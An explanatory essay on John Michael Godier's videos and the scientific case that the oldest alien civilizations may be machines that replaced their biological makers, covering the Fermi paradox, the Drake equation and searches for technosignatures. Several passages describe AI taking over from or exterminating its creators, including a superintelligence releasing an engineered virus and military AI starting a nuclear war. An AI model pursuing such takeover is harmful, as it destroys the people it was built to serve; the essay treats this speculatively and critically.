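# John Michael Godier on machine civilizations and AI as humanity's successor

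## Who Godier is and the question he asks

John Michael Godier is an American science fiction author and science communicator who makes videos about space, future technology and the chances of intelligent life elsewhere. He repeatedly returns to the idea that the oldest intelligences in the universe may be machines that took over from the species that built them, and that artificial intelligence could one day do the same to humanity. The idea is older than his videos, and the historian of science Steven Dick, the astronomer Seth Shostak and the philosopher Susan Schneider have all argued for some version of it. Godier explores it through stories and interviews for a large audience, and he often considers ideas that he doesn't necessarily hold.

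Godier, who works from St. Louis, published the novels *The Salvagers* and *Rescue at Io* in 2013 and *Supermind* in 2017. The hosts of the podcast Space Junk describe *Supermind* as a story about biological augmentation and supercomputer simulations of the universe. He also runs two YouTube channels. He promises "weekly documentary videos released randomly" on *John Michael Godier*, his channel of narrated essays, which had about 494,000 subscribers in October 2026. His interview show, Event Horizon, had about 334,000.

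According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the first guest on *Event Horizon* was Avi Loeb, a Harvard physicist best known for suggesting that some interstellar objects could be alien technology. The Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek and NASA's chief scientist James Green have also appeared. Other guests include Shostak, the Voyager project scientist Linda Spilker, and David Spergel, who chaired NASA's study of unidentified anomalous phenomena. Two members of Congress, Tim Burchett and Eric Burlison, have come on to discuss UFOs.

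### Where is everybody?

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where is everybody?", meaning extraterrestrials. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any evidence for them. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives reasons to expect them. Planets are common, the physics and chemistry that allowed life on Earth hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. A technological species then took about four billion years to evolve, but the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about seven billion years old. If evolution takes roughly as long on other planets as it did on Earth, their technological species should on average have a head start of 2.5 billion years on us.

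Fermi may not have meant anything so strong. Centauri Dreams (2015) reports Robert Gray's view that the name "Fermi paradox" rests on a misunderstanding, and notes that the phrase did not appear in print until 27 years later. Michael Hart made the stronger argument in 1975, reasoning that aliens are not here and therefore do not exist. Frank Tipler added in 1980 that self-replicating machine probes, travelling no faster than present-day spacecraft, could colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Since nobody has seen such a probe, he concluded that humans are probably alone.

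SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, tries to settle the matter by observation. It began with radio and now also looks for laser light and other technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as waste heat or probes. It has found nothing so far. The significance of that depends on how much astronomers have searched, and Crawford thinks they haven't searched nearly enough. The blurb for Shostak's visit to Event Horizon compares the search so far to a few bathtubs of water out of the world's oceans.

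Many proposed answers to the paradox involve a Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step so hard that few or no lineages go from dead matter to a civilization spread among the stars. The filter could lie in humanity's past. Life on Earth stayed single-celled for three billion years or more, and in a 2019 debate Godier outlined the case for placing the filter between the first life and complex organisms. His opponent Fraser Cain, who publishes Universe Today, raised the alternative that it lies in our future. Universe Today's *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox* adds that the filter has to stop practically every species, or some would regularly get past it. AI is one candidate. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a paper in which the astronomer Michael Garrett explores whether advanced AI cuts technological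 civilizations short.

### The Drake equation and its last factor

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote down the standard way of organizing all this in 1961:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that astronomers could detect now. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) defines R* as the rate of star formation, f_p as the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e as the number of habitable planets per system. Of those planets, f_l is the fraction where life arises, f_i the fraction where intelligence evolves, and f_c the fraction that develop detectable technology. L is the average time a civilization stays detectable.

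The first six factors multiply to give the number of new civilizations per year. Drake guessed that this rate was about one, which makes N equal to L, and he put both at 10,000, according to *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017). Crawford uses the same optimistic rate but an L of 1,000 years. The Galaxy would then hold about a thousand civilizations now, around one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and SETI could easily have missed it. Yet some ten billion civilizations would have come and gone over the Galaxy's history.

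Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, rewrite the equation in a form that makes the role of L plain:

$$N = N_{tot} \times \frac{L}{T_G}$$

N_tot is the number of civilizations that ever arose, and T_G is the age of the Galaxy, about ten billion years. If ten million civilizations arose and each lasted a thousand years, one of them, on average, is detectable today. If only ten arose and each lasted a billion years, the average is also one. The argument for machine civilizations relies on the second case.

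Balbi and Ćirković tested the point with a simulation. They scattered a million random technosignatures within a thousand light-years of Earth and gave them durations of up to a billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Then they kept only those whose signals could be reaching Earth now. The ones left were overwhelmingly long-lived, and this held when they changed their assumptions about when technosignatures first appear. This strong selection effect depends on some very long-lived technosignatures existing, which the simulation assumed. But *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* cites work suggesting that long durations are scarce for energy-intensive emissions.

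There is also some confusion about what L measures. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) describes how its meaning shifted from the lifetime of a civilization to the time over which it releases detectable signals. A civilization's signals could fade long before it ends, as Earth's radio signals may be doing, and its artifacts could outlast it. In *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), Jason Wright and colleagues object that the equation tacitly ties technology to living biospheres, when technology that began with biology may go on without it. On that reading, L does not end when the builders die, so an AI successor that kept running could lengthen it enormously, whereas AI as a Great Filter would shorten it.

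Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact limits the lifetime of technological civilizations to about 5,000 years in their most optimistic scenario. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. So if machine civilizations billions of years old exist, they are probably few or hard to notice.

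### A hundred and forty answers

Godier collects answers to the Fermi paradox. At the time of the 2019 debate he knew of 75, also the number in the subtitle of a well-known book by the astronomer Stephen Webb. In May 2026 he interviewed Paul Gilster, who writes the website Centauri Dreams, an appearance mentioned in Centauri Dreams' *Przybylski’s Star* (2026). In the interview, Event Horizon's *Alien Probes, the Fermi Paradox, and What We’re Missing with Paul Gilster*, he put the count at 140, "including variations on a theme". He took the length of the list as a sign of how "unconstrained" the problem is, which seems right, because there is almost no data to rule answers out.

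Most of the essays take one of these answers and follow it through. In an online listing, *where is everyone?*, a three-hour compilation with Godier and Webb, appears next to essays on "the AI farm hypothesis", on rare fire, on most alien civilizations being aquatic, on all of them becoming nanotechnological, and on the road to intelligence leading to extinction. The last two can hardly both be true. Such essays are best read as exploring what would follow if a given answer were true. Someone who spread his confidence evenly over 140 rival answers would give each of them less than one percent. A Godier video about machines replacing their makers therefore shows that he finds the scenario worth a twenty-minute video, but not that he thinks it happened.

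The interviews need the same care, because an episode's title often states the guest's thesis. "Why We May Be the Only Intelligent Life in the Universe", for example, covers a paper by the astronomer David Kipping. In the 2026 conversation, Gilster, not Godier, remarked that an advanced culture might become non-biological.

Godier told Gilster that his gut feeling, "completely unscientific" though based on an informed opinion, is that intelligence is very rare and too far away. He thinks humans may find it someday but will probably never meet it. His reason is that Earth has had a great many species and only one became technological, after billions of years, though he allows that Neanderthals might have managed something. He expressed a similar view after the 2019 debate, when he told Universe Today by email that intelligent life is "so rare that we'll never see it".

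We can infer little about how common intelligence is from its having evolved once on Earth, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where that happened at least once. How long it took and the lack of repeats are slightly better evidence, though Gilster answered with Jason Wright's point that a technological species that lived here millions of years ago might have left no trace. Crawford's arithmetic is a bigger problem for Godier. Most rocky planets have had more than the four billion years intelligence took on Earth, so slowness alone does not make it rare.

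*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) gives Godier some support. Its model also allows for life dying out and for limits on how far away we can detect it. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability of contact was below 0.42, and it fell below 0.06 when habitable planets follow a timetable like Earth's. In that case, we should expect silence. Crawford reaches a similar conclusion to Godier's by a different argument. He sees only two workable answers, that aliens are hiding from us or that they have always been rare, and he doubts the first because many separate civilizations would be unlikely to follow the same rules.

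Gilster suspected that life is nearly everywhere but that only one to ten civilizations are active in the Milky Way now, because civilizations don't last. He took this as agreement with Godier, but they explain the scarcity by different factors in the Drake equation. Godier attributes it to the factors for intelligence and technology, while Gilster attributes it largely to L, the length of time a civilization lasts. If Gilster is right, long-lived machine civilizations are unlikely, but if Godier is right, nothing follows about them either way, because we can't infer from how seldom intelligence starts how long it lasts or what it ends up running on.

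Suppose that ten civilizations have arisen in the Galaxy's ten-billion-year history. Nine were biological and died out after a thousand years each, while the tenth left machines that ran for a billion years. At a randomly chosen moment in that history, the chance of finding the machines is one in ten, and the chance of finding any of the other nine is about one in a million. Intelligence in this example is rare enough to fit Godier's view, yet an observer who found some would almost certainly be looking at machines. This result depends on the assumption that the machines last a billion years, which needs its own argument.

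### What "postbiological" covers

Such beings are usually called postbiological, meaning that they descend from biological beings but no longer run on an evolved biological body or brain. Crawford writes of technologically capable "entities" instead of "life" because non-biological ones may be possible and could outnumber the biological ones that came before them. The World Science Festival, announcing a panel with Schneider, asked whether what is out there is biological life, artificial intelligence or "some combination of both". A species could become postbiological by at least three routes, which people often treat as one.

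One possibility is replacement, in which a species builds artificial intelligences that come to do the thinking and deciding, whether they push their makers aside or outlive them. Nobody's mind carries over into the machines, which descend from the species only in the sense that it made them, perhaps with some of its knowledge and values built in.

Merging is slower. People add artificial parts to their bodies and brains, and each generation relies on them more, until the remaining biology no longer matters or is gone. A person with an implant is not postbiological, and there may be no particular day when people become so. Their society could look continuous to its members throughout.

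Engineers would upload a mind by copying the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. This would work only if minds can run on something other than neurons. Even if they can, philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person or a copy of someone who has died.

An astronomer a thousand light-years away might not be able to tell these histories apart, since each can end in a machine civilization, a society whose main intelligent members are artificial. They are very different for the species concerned, because replacement can mean extinction, whereas people who merged with machines or uploaded their minds might say that they had survived.

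## Why the oldest civilizations might be machines: Dick, Shostak and Schneider

In *The Biological Universe* (1996), Steven Dick told the history of the debate over extraterrestrial life, in which most people had pictured aliens as living things. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he proposed that most intelligence in the universe may no longer be biological. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway had already argued in 1966 that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to take over. Dick thought nobody had followed the idea to its conclusion, because people rarely think about culture over millions of years.

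### Dick's postbiological universe

Dick's argument has three premises, and the one about age is the easiest to defend. He says the universe is 13.7 billion years old and the first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes another five billion years, roughly as it did on Earth, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. The oldest stars in our own Galaxy are younger, so he puts the earliest date for intelligence here at four to five billion years ago. He also cites other astronomers' estimates, which range from 1.7 to 8 billion years. The lowest is a median age and doesn't belong in a range of maximum ages, but any of these figures would be enough for his argument.

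Dick's argument also requires civilizations to last, and the only example he has is humanity, which has had radio for about a century. People often object that civilizations rise and fall, but Dick replies that human civilization as a whole has survived five thousand years of such collapses. He thinks some part of it would probably survive even a nuclear war. Impacts big enough to bring down civilization happen about every 300,000 years, and impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen every few tens of millions of years, but a species that had spread into space might survive both. These arguments show that very long lifetimes are possible, but not that they are typical.

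His third premise is that culture eventually overtakes biology. Technology has changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, while the capacity of the human brain has not changed. Dick admits that social scientists have no accepted theory of how culture evolves, so he extrapolates from current trends and adds what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the main force behind cultural change is the drive to preserve and increase knowledge and intelligence. In his words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues on Darwinian grounds that intelligence helps a society compete, so a society that passes up the chance to increase it risks losing out to others, or to AI.

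Dick's argument assumes that machines can match human minds. Genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but he thinks the structure of the brain limits how much. He therefore expects a technological civilization to be biological for its first hundred years, a mixture of biology and machine until about a thousand, and postbiological after that. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so he concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological.

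That last figure is a share of one civilization's lifetime. It equals the share of civilizations only if practically all of them become postbiological and then last a billion years. If most end early, biological civilizations are much more common than that. Dick's more careful claim is that if technological civilizations typically last more than a thousand years, we probably live in a postbiological universe.

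### Tipler's missing probes

Frank Tipler had already used intelligent machines to argue the opposite, that the absence of self-replicating probes means we are alone. Such a probe would travel to a star, build copies of itself from local material and send them on to other stars. Only one civilization in the Galaxy's history would have to launch one for probes to end up everywhere, including here.

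Dick replies that Tipler's conclusion is not rigorous. As he describes it, Tipler gave the probes roughly human intelligence but left them under the control of a biological species. Dick says that if the argument is flawed and aliens do exist, their machines may well have become the main form of intelligence over such long periods. He explains what to expect if Tipler is wrong, but he doesn't show where the argument fails. He comes closest when he suggests that machines may have a very different psychology from biological beings, so we can't assume that they would spread.

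De Visscher (2020) gives a more detailed version of that reply in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, though he does expect machines to spread quickly. He suggests that we don't notice them because they have no interest in us and treat any detectable signal as a waste of resources. Tipler could answer that one exception would be enough. De Visscher proposes that machine intelligences would merge when they met, leaving no rogues, but he calls this part of his paper "speculative at best".

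If anything, AI makes Tipler's argument stronger. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that with autonomous robots and manufacturing in space, interstellar expansion no longer requires a heroic migration of living beings. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) infers from the lack of machine colonists that machines never become conscious and remain tools. I don't think that follows, since a probe could copy itself and move on without being conscious. The lack of visible probes is evidence against machines that spread everywhere and leave traces, but it is consistent with a machine civilization that stayed around a few stars.

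### Shostak's timescale argument

Dick allowed up to a thousand years for the change from biology to machines. Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, expects it to take much less time. In his Caltech talk *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, Shostak (2009) compared the horse, which took 60 million years to grow from knee height to its present size, with his own computers, which became a thousand times faster in about 30 years. Human brains can't grow much, he joked, because women already have trouble giving birth to babies with such big heads. He called this a "timescale argument" and said it makes no difference whether AI arrives in 2020, 2050 or 2100.

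His conference abstract from the same year, *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (Shostak, 2009), describes biological civilizations as "a very short-lived prey". Shortly before the full paper appeared in 2010, Space.com's *Looking for E.T.?* quoted him saying that societies able to make contact are "at most only a few hundred years away" from turning to artificial intelligence. In an essay for Caltech alumni, he expects humans to build thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio. The step seems natural to him because computers followed radio so quickly. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he said in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*.

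Radio is about 130 years old, and AI progress so far fits this timetable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. On mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

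Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will match or surpass people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which reported in June 2026, estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Even 2050 is only about 150 years after the invention of radio. In *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them*, Rees and Livio mention more cautious scientists who expect machines to take centuries to surpass us, which would still be roughly the timescale Shostak has in mind.

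So the "few hundred years" premise looks sound for when a species like ours builds very capable AI, but less certain for when machines take over. METR's tasks are largely software, whereas a machine civilization would also have to run its own mines, chip factories and power stations without help. Shostak's argument also requires those machines to last. He says they have no obvious limit to their existence because they can be repaired indefinitely, but no machine has yet maintained itself for long without people.

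### Schneider on alien minds

The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts the short transition and asks what kind of minds would come out of it. In *Alien minds* (2015), she argues that the most sophisticated alien civilizations will be postbiological and will tend to be superintelligent, exceeding the best human-level intelligence in every field. She developed this argument in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), an essay first published in 2016. The transition may take only a few hundred years, and the oldest civilizations could be billions of years older than ours, so they would have had plenty of time for it.

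She also explains why synthetic minds would surpass biological ones. Neurons peak at about 200 hertz, while transistors run at gigahertz speeds. The skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain, but engineers can keep enlarging a machine. Speed alone does not make a machine more intelligent, since Schneider judged brains far more intelligent than the much faster computers of the time. Durability matters more here. An AI can keep backups, run in several places at once and survive interstellar journeys that would kill a living thing, which would help it last.

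Some of the first superintelligences might be loosely modelled on the brains of the species that built them. They could keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction, and we might roughly understand them. Others would redesign themselves until we couldn't recognize them, which is one reason Schneider warns against advertising our presence. The brain-like ones pose a problem for Dick's reply to Tipler, because machines that kept the goal of reproducing would be the most likely to spread.

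Schneider doubts that such minds would be conscious, in the sense that it would feel like something to be them. Silicon may lack some property of neurons that matters for experience. Engineers may also avoid making conscious machines, because using them to fight wars or clean up nuclear reactors would look like slavery. Her third reason is efficiency, since a superintelligence that had mastered everything might have no use for consciousness. In humans, consciousness accompanies new tasks that need attention, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on nonconscious processing.

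The efficiency argument is the least convincing of these. A superintelligence would still meet new problems at the edge of its knowledge or when dealing with other superintelligences, and the features that accompany consciousness in human brains may not do so in other systems. Schneider proposes testing whether silicon can support consciousness by replacing parts of the brain involved in attention and working memory with chips, then checking whether patients lose any experience. But if a chip did exactly the same job as the neurons, patients would report the same things whether or not their experience had changed. If they did report a loss, the chip might be a poor copy.

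### Counting civilization-years

We can put the argument into numbers by counting civilization-years, the total time that civilizations of each kind exist. Suppose that 100 civilizations each spend 200 years as biological beings with radio, and that one of them then becomes a machine civilization lasting a million years. The biological years add up to 20,000 and the machine years to 1,000,000, so machines account for 98% of the total. In general, if each civilization has *B* biological years and a fraction *p* of them go on to have *M* machine years, the machine share is:

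$$\text{machine share} = \frac{pM}{B + pM}$$

With *B* at 200 years and *p* at one in a hundred, the share depends on *M* as follows:

| Length of machine phase | Machine share of civilization-years |
|---|---|
| 200 years | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 33% |
| 20,000 years | 50% |
| 1 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 99.998% |

Shostak is right that the exact date of AI hardly matters if machines last a million years. Doubling the biological phase to 400 years only lowers their share from 98% to 96%. Cutting the machine phase to 10,000 years instead lowers it to 33%. Rahvar and Rouhani derive a 5,000-year limit from the lack of contact. If intelligence is common and that limit applies to machines too, their share is 20%.

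De Visscher's simulation is also sensitive to the assumed lifetimes. He ran the Drake equation 100,000 times with random values for its factors, and treated building an AI that can communicate between the stars as an extra hurdle. In his base case, the median lifetime was 1,000 years for biological civilizations and a million for machines. The median numbers in the Galaxy were about equal, at 0.46 biological and 0.68 machine intelligences, because the extra hurdle roughly cancelled the machines' longer lifetime. When he gave both kinds the same lifetimes, biological intelligences were about 100 times as common as machines. When he raised the median machine lifetime to 100 million years, machines were over 200 times as common as biological intelligences.

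He nevertheless concludes that machines are more likely to dominate in every case, because he counts the Galaxy as machine-dominated whenever it contains at least one machine intelligence, however many biological ones there are. He justifies this rule by arguing that machines would spread faster. Under it, machines dominate in 48% of runs and biology in 29%, even with equal lifetimes. Anyone who doubts that machines would spread, perhaps because we see no sign of it, has little reason to accept the rule.

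### Where the argument could fail

The most obvious weakness is that we know of only one species that has invented radio, and it hasn't become a machine civilization. Defenders can reply that not every species needs to convert, and that one in a hundred is enough in the example. But that reply works only if the machines last a very long time, and we have no examples of that either.

The Intelligence Principle could also be wrong. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, adopt it as a starting point, but it remains an extrapolation from human history. Dick considers whether moral objections could stop a species from replacing itself, and thinks they would weaken in the long run. His principle relies on competition, though, and a united species that banned superintelligence would have no rivals at home to outcompete it.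 The ban would have to last as long as the species, and one lapse in a million years might end it. But similar reasoning counts against the machines, which would have to get through the same million years without one fatal war or mistake.

A species might instead improve its own biology. Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" partly because she would also apply it to a mind that became superintelligent through purely biological enhancements. Shostak thinks upgrading biology is a passing stage. He compares putting chips in brains to putting an engine in a horse, and says that sooner or later you get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. He may be right about speed, but a civilization doesn't have to think as fast as possible to survive. According to *SETI in 2020* (2021), Kipping and colleagues showed that any species we contact should have been technological for far longer than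 we have, even if most such species don't last long. That is a good reason to expect old civilizations, but their members could still be biological, if heavily engineered.

Doubts about consciousness give a species a reason to stay biological and keep AI as a tool. If its members believe that machines feel nothing, they might see uploading as death, and handing over to AI as leaving a civilization with no conscious members. If one such species in the example used its tools to survive for a million years, the machine share would fall from 98% to just under half. The reply is that refusing to upload prevents only a voluntary change. An AI wouldn't have to be conscious to take over, and its makers' doubts wouldn't stop it.

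Machines might also die along with their makers. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that technological civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years, because AI develops faster than the ability to settle other planets. In one of his scenarios, military AI starts a nuclear war that destroys both biological and artificial intelligence. In another, a superintelligence wipes out its makers with an engineered virus, but that would leave the superintelligence running. Only the first kind of disaster would keep the machine phase short, and only if it happened before the machines could survive without their makers.

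## What machine civilizations would mean for the search

If most old civilizations are machines, astronomers may be looking in the wrong places. Since Frank Drake's Project Ozma in 1960, SETI has usually listened for signals from stars like the Sun, ideally ones with a planet where water could be liquid. In an essay for the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, Shostak cites estimates that between a tenth and a fifth of star systems have an Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone, which makes tens of billions of possible targets in the Galaxy.

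Machines wouldn't need water or air. They would need energy to run and matter to repair and extend themselves, and a small, wet planet isn't an especially good source of either. In his conference abstract, Shostak grants that looking for Earth-like worlds might be the best way to find biological life, but he thinks it could mislead us about where to find intelligence.

### Hot stars, black holes and dark clouds

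In a 2010 paper described in *Looking for E.T.?*, Shostak suggested searching where energy and matter are plentiful. Hot stars put out far more energy than the Sun. Black holes and neutron stars are good candidates because matter falling towards them can release more than ten times as much energy per kilogram as nuclear fusion. He also suggested Bok globules, dense clouds of dust and gas about ten degrees Celsius above absolute zero, because machinery is more efficient in cold surroundings that can absorb its heat.

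The hottest stars burn out in a few million years, which is probably too soon for intelligence to evolve beside them. Machines there would have to come from somewhere else and leave before the star died. Bok globules are temporary too, since many collapse into stars. Black holes and neutron stars last far longer, so they best fit the idea of machines billions of years old.

In the later essay, Shostak mostly recommends scanning as much of the sky as possible and noting anything odd. One of his more specific ideas is that old machines might want to exchange findings with others in distant parts of the universe. If two of them sat at black holes on opposite sides of our sky, a beam between them would pass near us, so astronomers could check such pairs. He also thinks machines might keep backup copies at a safe distance and send them updates, but he doubts our instruments would intercept these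 transmissions.

Shostak called his conference presentation on these ideas "a very speculative talk", according to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*. He also gives a reason to keep listening to habitable planets. He argues that biological aliens must be curious, or they would never have discovered the laws of nature and built transmitters, but machines might not share that curiosity or care whether anyone finds them. A civilization's biological phase may be short, but it could be the only time it tries to make contact.

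The blurb for Shostak's Event Horizon episode compares the search so far to a few bathtubs of water from an ocean. If machines can live around any star, or between the stars, astronomers have searched an even smaller share of the possible locations than that comparison suggests.

### Computing in the cold

The opposing view is that machines would avoid hot, bright places. Computers erase information as they work, if only to correct errors, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least this much energy:

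$$E_{min} = kT \ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that, so the same energy allows a hundred times as many erasures. Today's computers use thousands of times the minimum, but a civilization with millions of years to improve its machines might get close to it.

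In 2006, Ćirković and Bradbury proposed on similar grounds that machine civilizations would move to the cool outer regions of galaxies. On Event Horizon in 2026, Godier suggested that very advanced civilizations might be "very quiet because they're very efficient". Paul Gilster agreed, and added that because computation works best in the cold, a non-biological culture might drift away from the large bright galaxies to places where we would hardly notice it. Gilster's *Computation Between the Stars* (Centauri Dreams, 2018) had mentioned the physicist Paul Davies's speculation about minds that live in interstellar space and exploit its extreme cold.

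Shostak doesn't think machines would gain much by moving to the outskirts of a galaxy. He points out that space is cold almost everywhere, and that efficiency depends on the ratio between the temperatures of the energy source and the surroundings. An ideal engine running between a 6,000 K star and surroundings at 30 K turns 99.5% of the heat into work, and moving it somewhere at 3 K raises that only to 99.95%. His argument is right about the engine but leaves out the computer, which can erase ten times as many bits per joule of work at 3 K as at 30 K. Getting rid of the heat is a bigger problem. A surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat as the same surface at 300 K, so cold machines would have to be enormous or slow.

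Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use Landauer's formula to consider when a civilization should compute, rather than where. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore gather its resources, shut down and wait. Sandberg and his colleagues call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, because sleeping machines would give off little heat.

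The plan requires a civilization to hold together and defend its territory for an extremely long time. Sleepers would want to stop natural processes from wasting the resources they were saving, so astronomers could test the idea by checking whether there is less of that waste than we would expect from ordinary physics.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics behind the hypothesis is wrong. The enormous gain from waiting depends on the assumption that a computer can only dump its waste heat into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can supply the energy for erasing bits, and the cold object can absorb the waste heat, until both reach the same temperature. The number of erasures this allows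 doesn't depend on how cold the background is, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting.

On their account, a civilization would have a reason to sleep only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all such differences. It would therefore have a reason to expand now, which makes the silence harder to explain. Their reply does not undermine the argument for cold places, since a colder machine still gets more computing out of each joule of starlight.

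### Looking for waste heat

Any machine, however efficient, must give off the energy it uses as heat. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilizations that surround a star with collectors to capture its light. Such a Dyson sphere, more plausibly a swarm of satellites than a solid shell, would make the star look dim in visible light but bright in the infrared. Centauri Dreams' *Project Hephaistos and the Hunt for Astroengineering* (2024) favours this kind of search because it assumes nothing about whether aliens want to communicate. The search also doesn't depend on whether they are biological or machines.

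Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for Dyson spheres in *Project Hephaistos* by combining measurements from the Gaia satellite with two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE. They narrowed five million sources within about 1,000 light-years to seven candidates, labelled A to G. All seven appeared to be red dwarfs (small, dim stars) with extra infrared light that fitted a simple model of a Dyson sphere.

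The candidates have not held up well. Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon found radio sources near A, B and G, and suggested that the infrared light came from distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) presents sharper radio images of candidate G and adds that such galaxies might account for all seven candidates.

*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined nine candidates, including three newer ones but not G. It reports significant contamination in B and C, weaker signs in A, H and J, and no obvious problem in D, E, F and I. But *Project Hephaistos* (2026), which covers James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates, describes galaxies only about one arcsecond from D and E. That leaves only F and I, of the nine, without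 an obvious contaminant.

So many false alarms are less surprising in a sample this large. By one estimate in the 2026 *Project Hephaistos* paper, about 12 stars in a million have a suitably red galaxy so close behind them that WISE would blur the two together, which makes about 60 among five million stars. The paper cautions that the survey's other checks would have rejected many of these, but only a few had to pass to produce the whole list.

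Even if F and I turn out to be galaxies too, the survey will have ruled out only fairly warm Dyson spheres. One built at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would have a temperature of about 390 K and glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. A sphere 100 times wider would be at 39 K and glow most brightly at about 74 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest band, at 22 micrometres. Machines that computed at such low temperatures could have surrounded a nearby star without producing the infrared excess the survey looked for.

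### Probes close to home

Some machines might be much nearer than that. In 1960, Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilization could send probes full of information to other stars instead of radio messages. Godier told Gilster on Event Horizon that we can now look for such probes. He imagined one that had been here for a billion years and could give us a record of Earth's natural history. Gilster thought a probe would be extremely hard to find unless it revealed itself, and said that if he were building one, he would probably have it watch and wait.

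Godier has also interviewed John Gertz, who argues that aliens would communicate through a network of relay probes. If he is right, the nearest transmitter could be inside the Solar System, and a telescope pointed at a distant star would probably miss it. A search for probes also depends less on timing than a search for signals, because a radio message passes the Earth once, while a dead probe on the Moon could still be there millions of years after its makers had gone.

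### Why AI doesn't explain the silence

If an AI destroys the civilization that built it and survives, it becomes a new civilization that should be at least as easy to see as the old one. So the popular answer to the Fermi paradox that civilizations are destroyed by their own AI may not explain why we haven't seen any.

Garrett's 2024 paper on AI as a Great Filter runs into this problem. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he gets one new civilization per century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, so we shouldn't be surprised that we haven't heard from them. But he also says that a superintelligence probably wouldn't need its makers, and that a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. He takes the lack of any visible civilization on that scale as further evidence for a filter.

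If one civilization arose per century, about 100 million would have appeared in the past ten billion years. If only one in a million left behind machines that lasted, there would have been a hundred machine civilizations, and any of them could have spread. AI therefore explains the silence only if it almost always disappears with its makers, or if the surviving machines are hard to detect.

Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, explores the possibility that they are hard to see. He suggests that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived, but that their technology soon becomes something we can't recognize. He calculates how long a civilization stays detectable as follows:

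$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{K_{max}}{K_{min}}\right)$$

*K*_min is the technological level at which we could first detect it, *K*_max is the level at which we no longer could, and *α* is its rate of progress. Garrett assumes that technology improves a million-fold between the two levels. The last column below multiplies his results by his rate of one new civilization per century:

| Time for technology to double | Time detectable | Detectable civilizations in the Galaxy |
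|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

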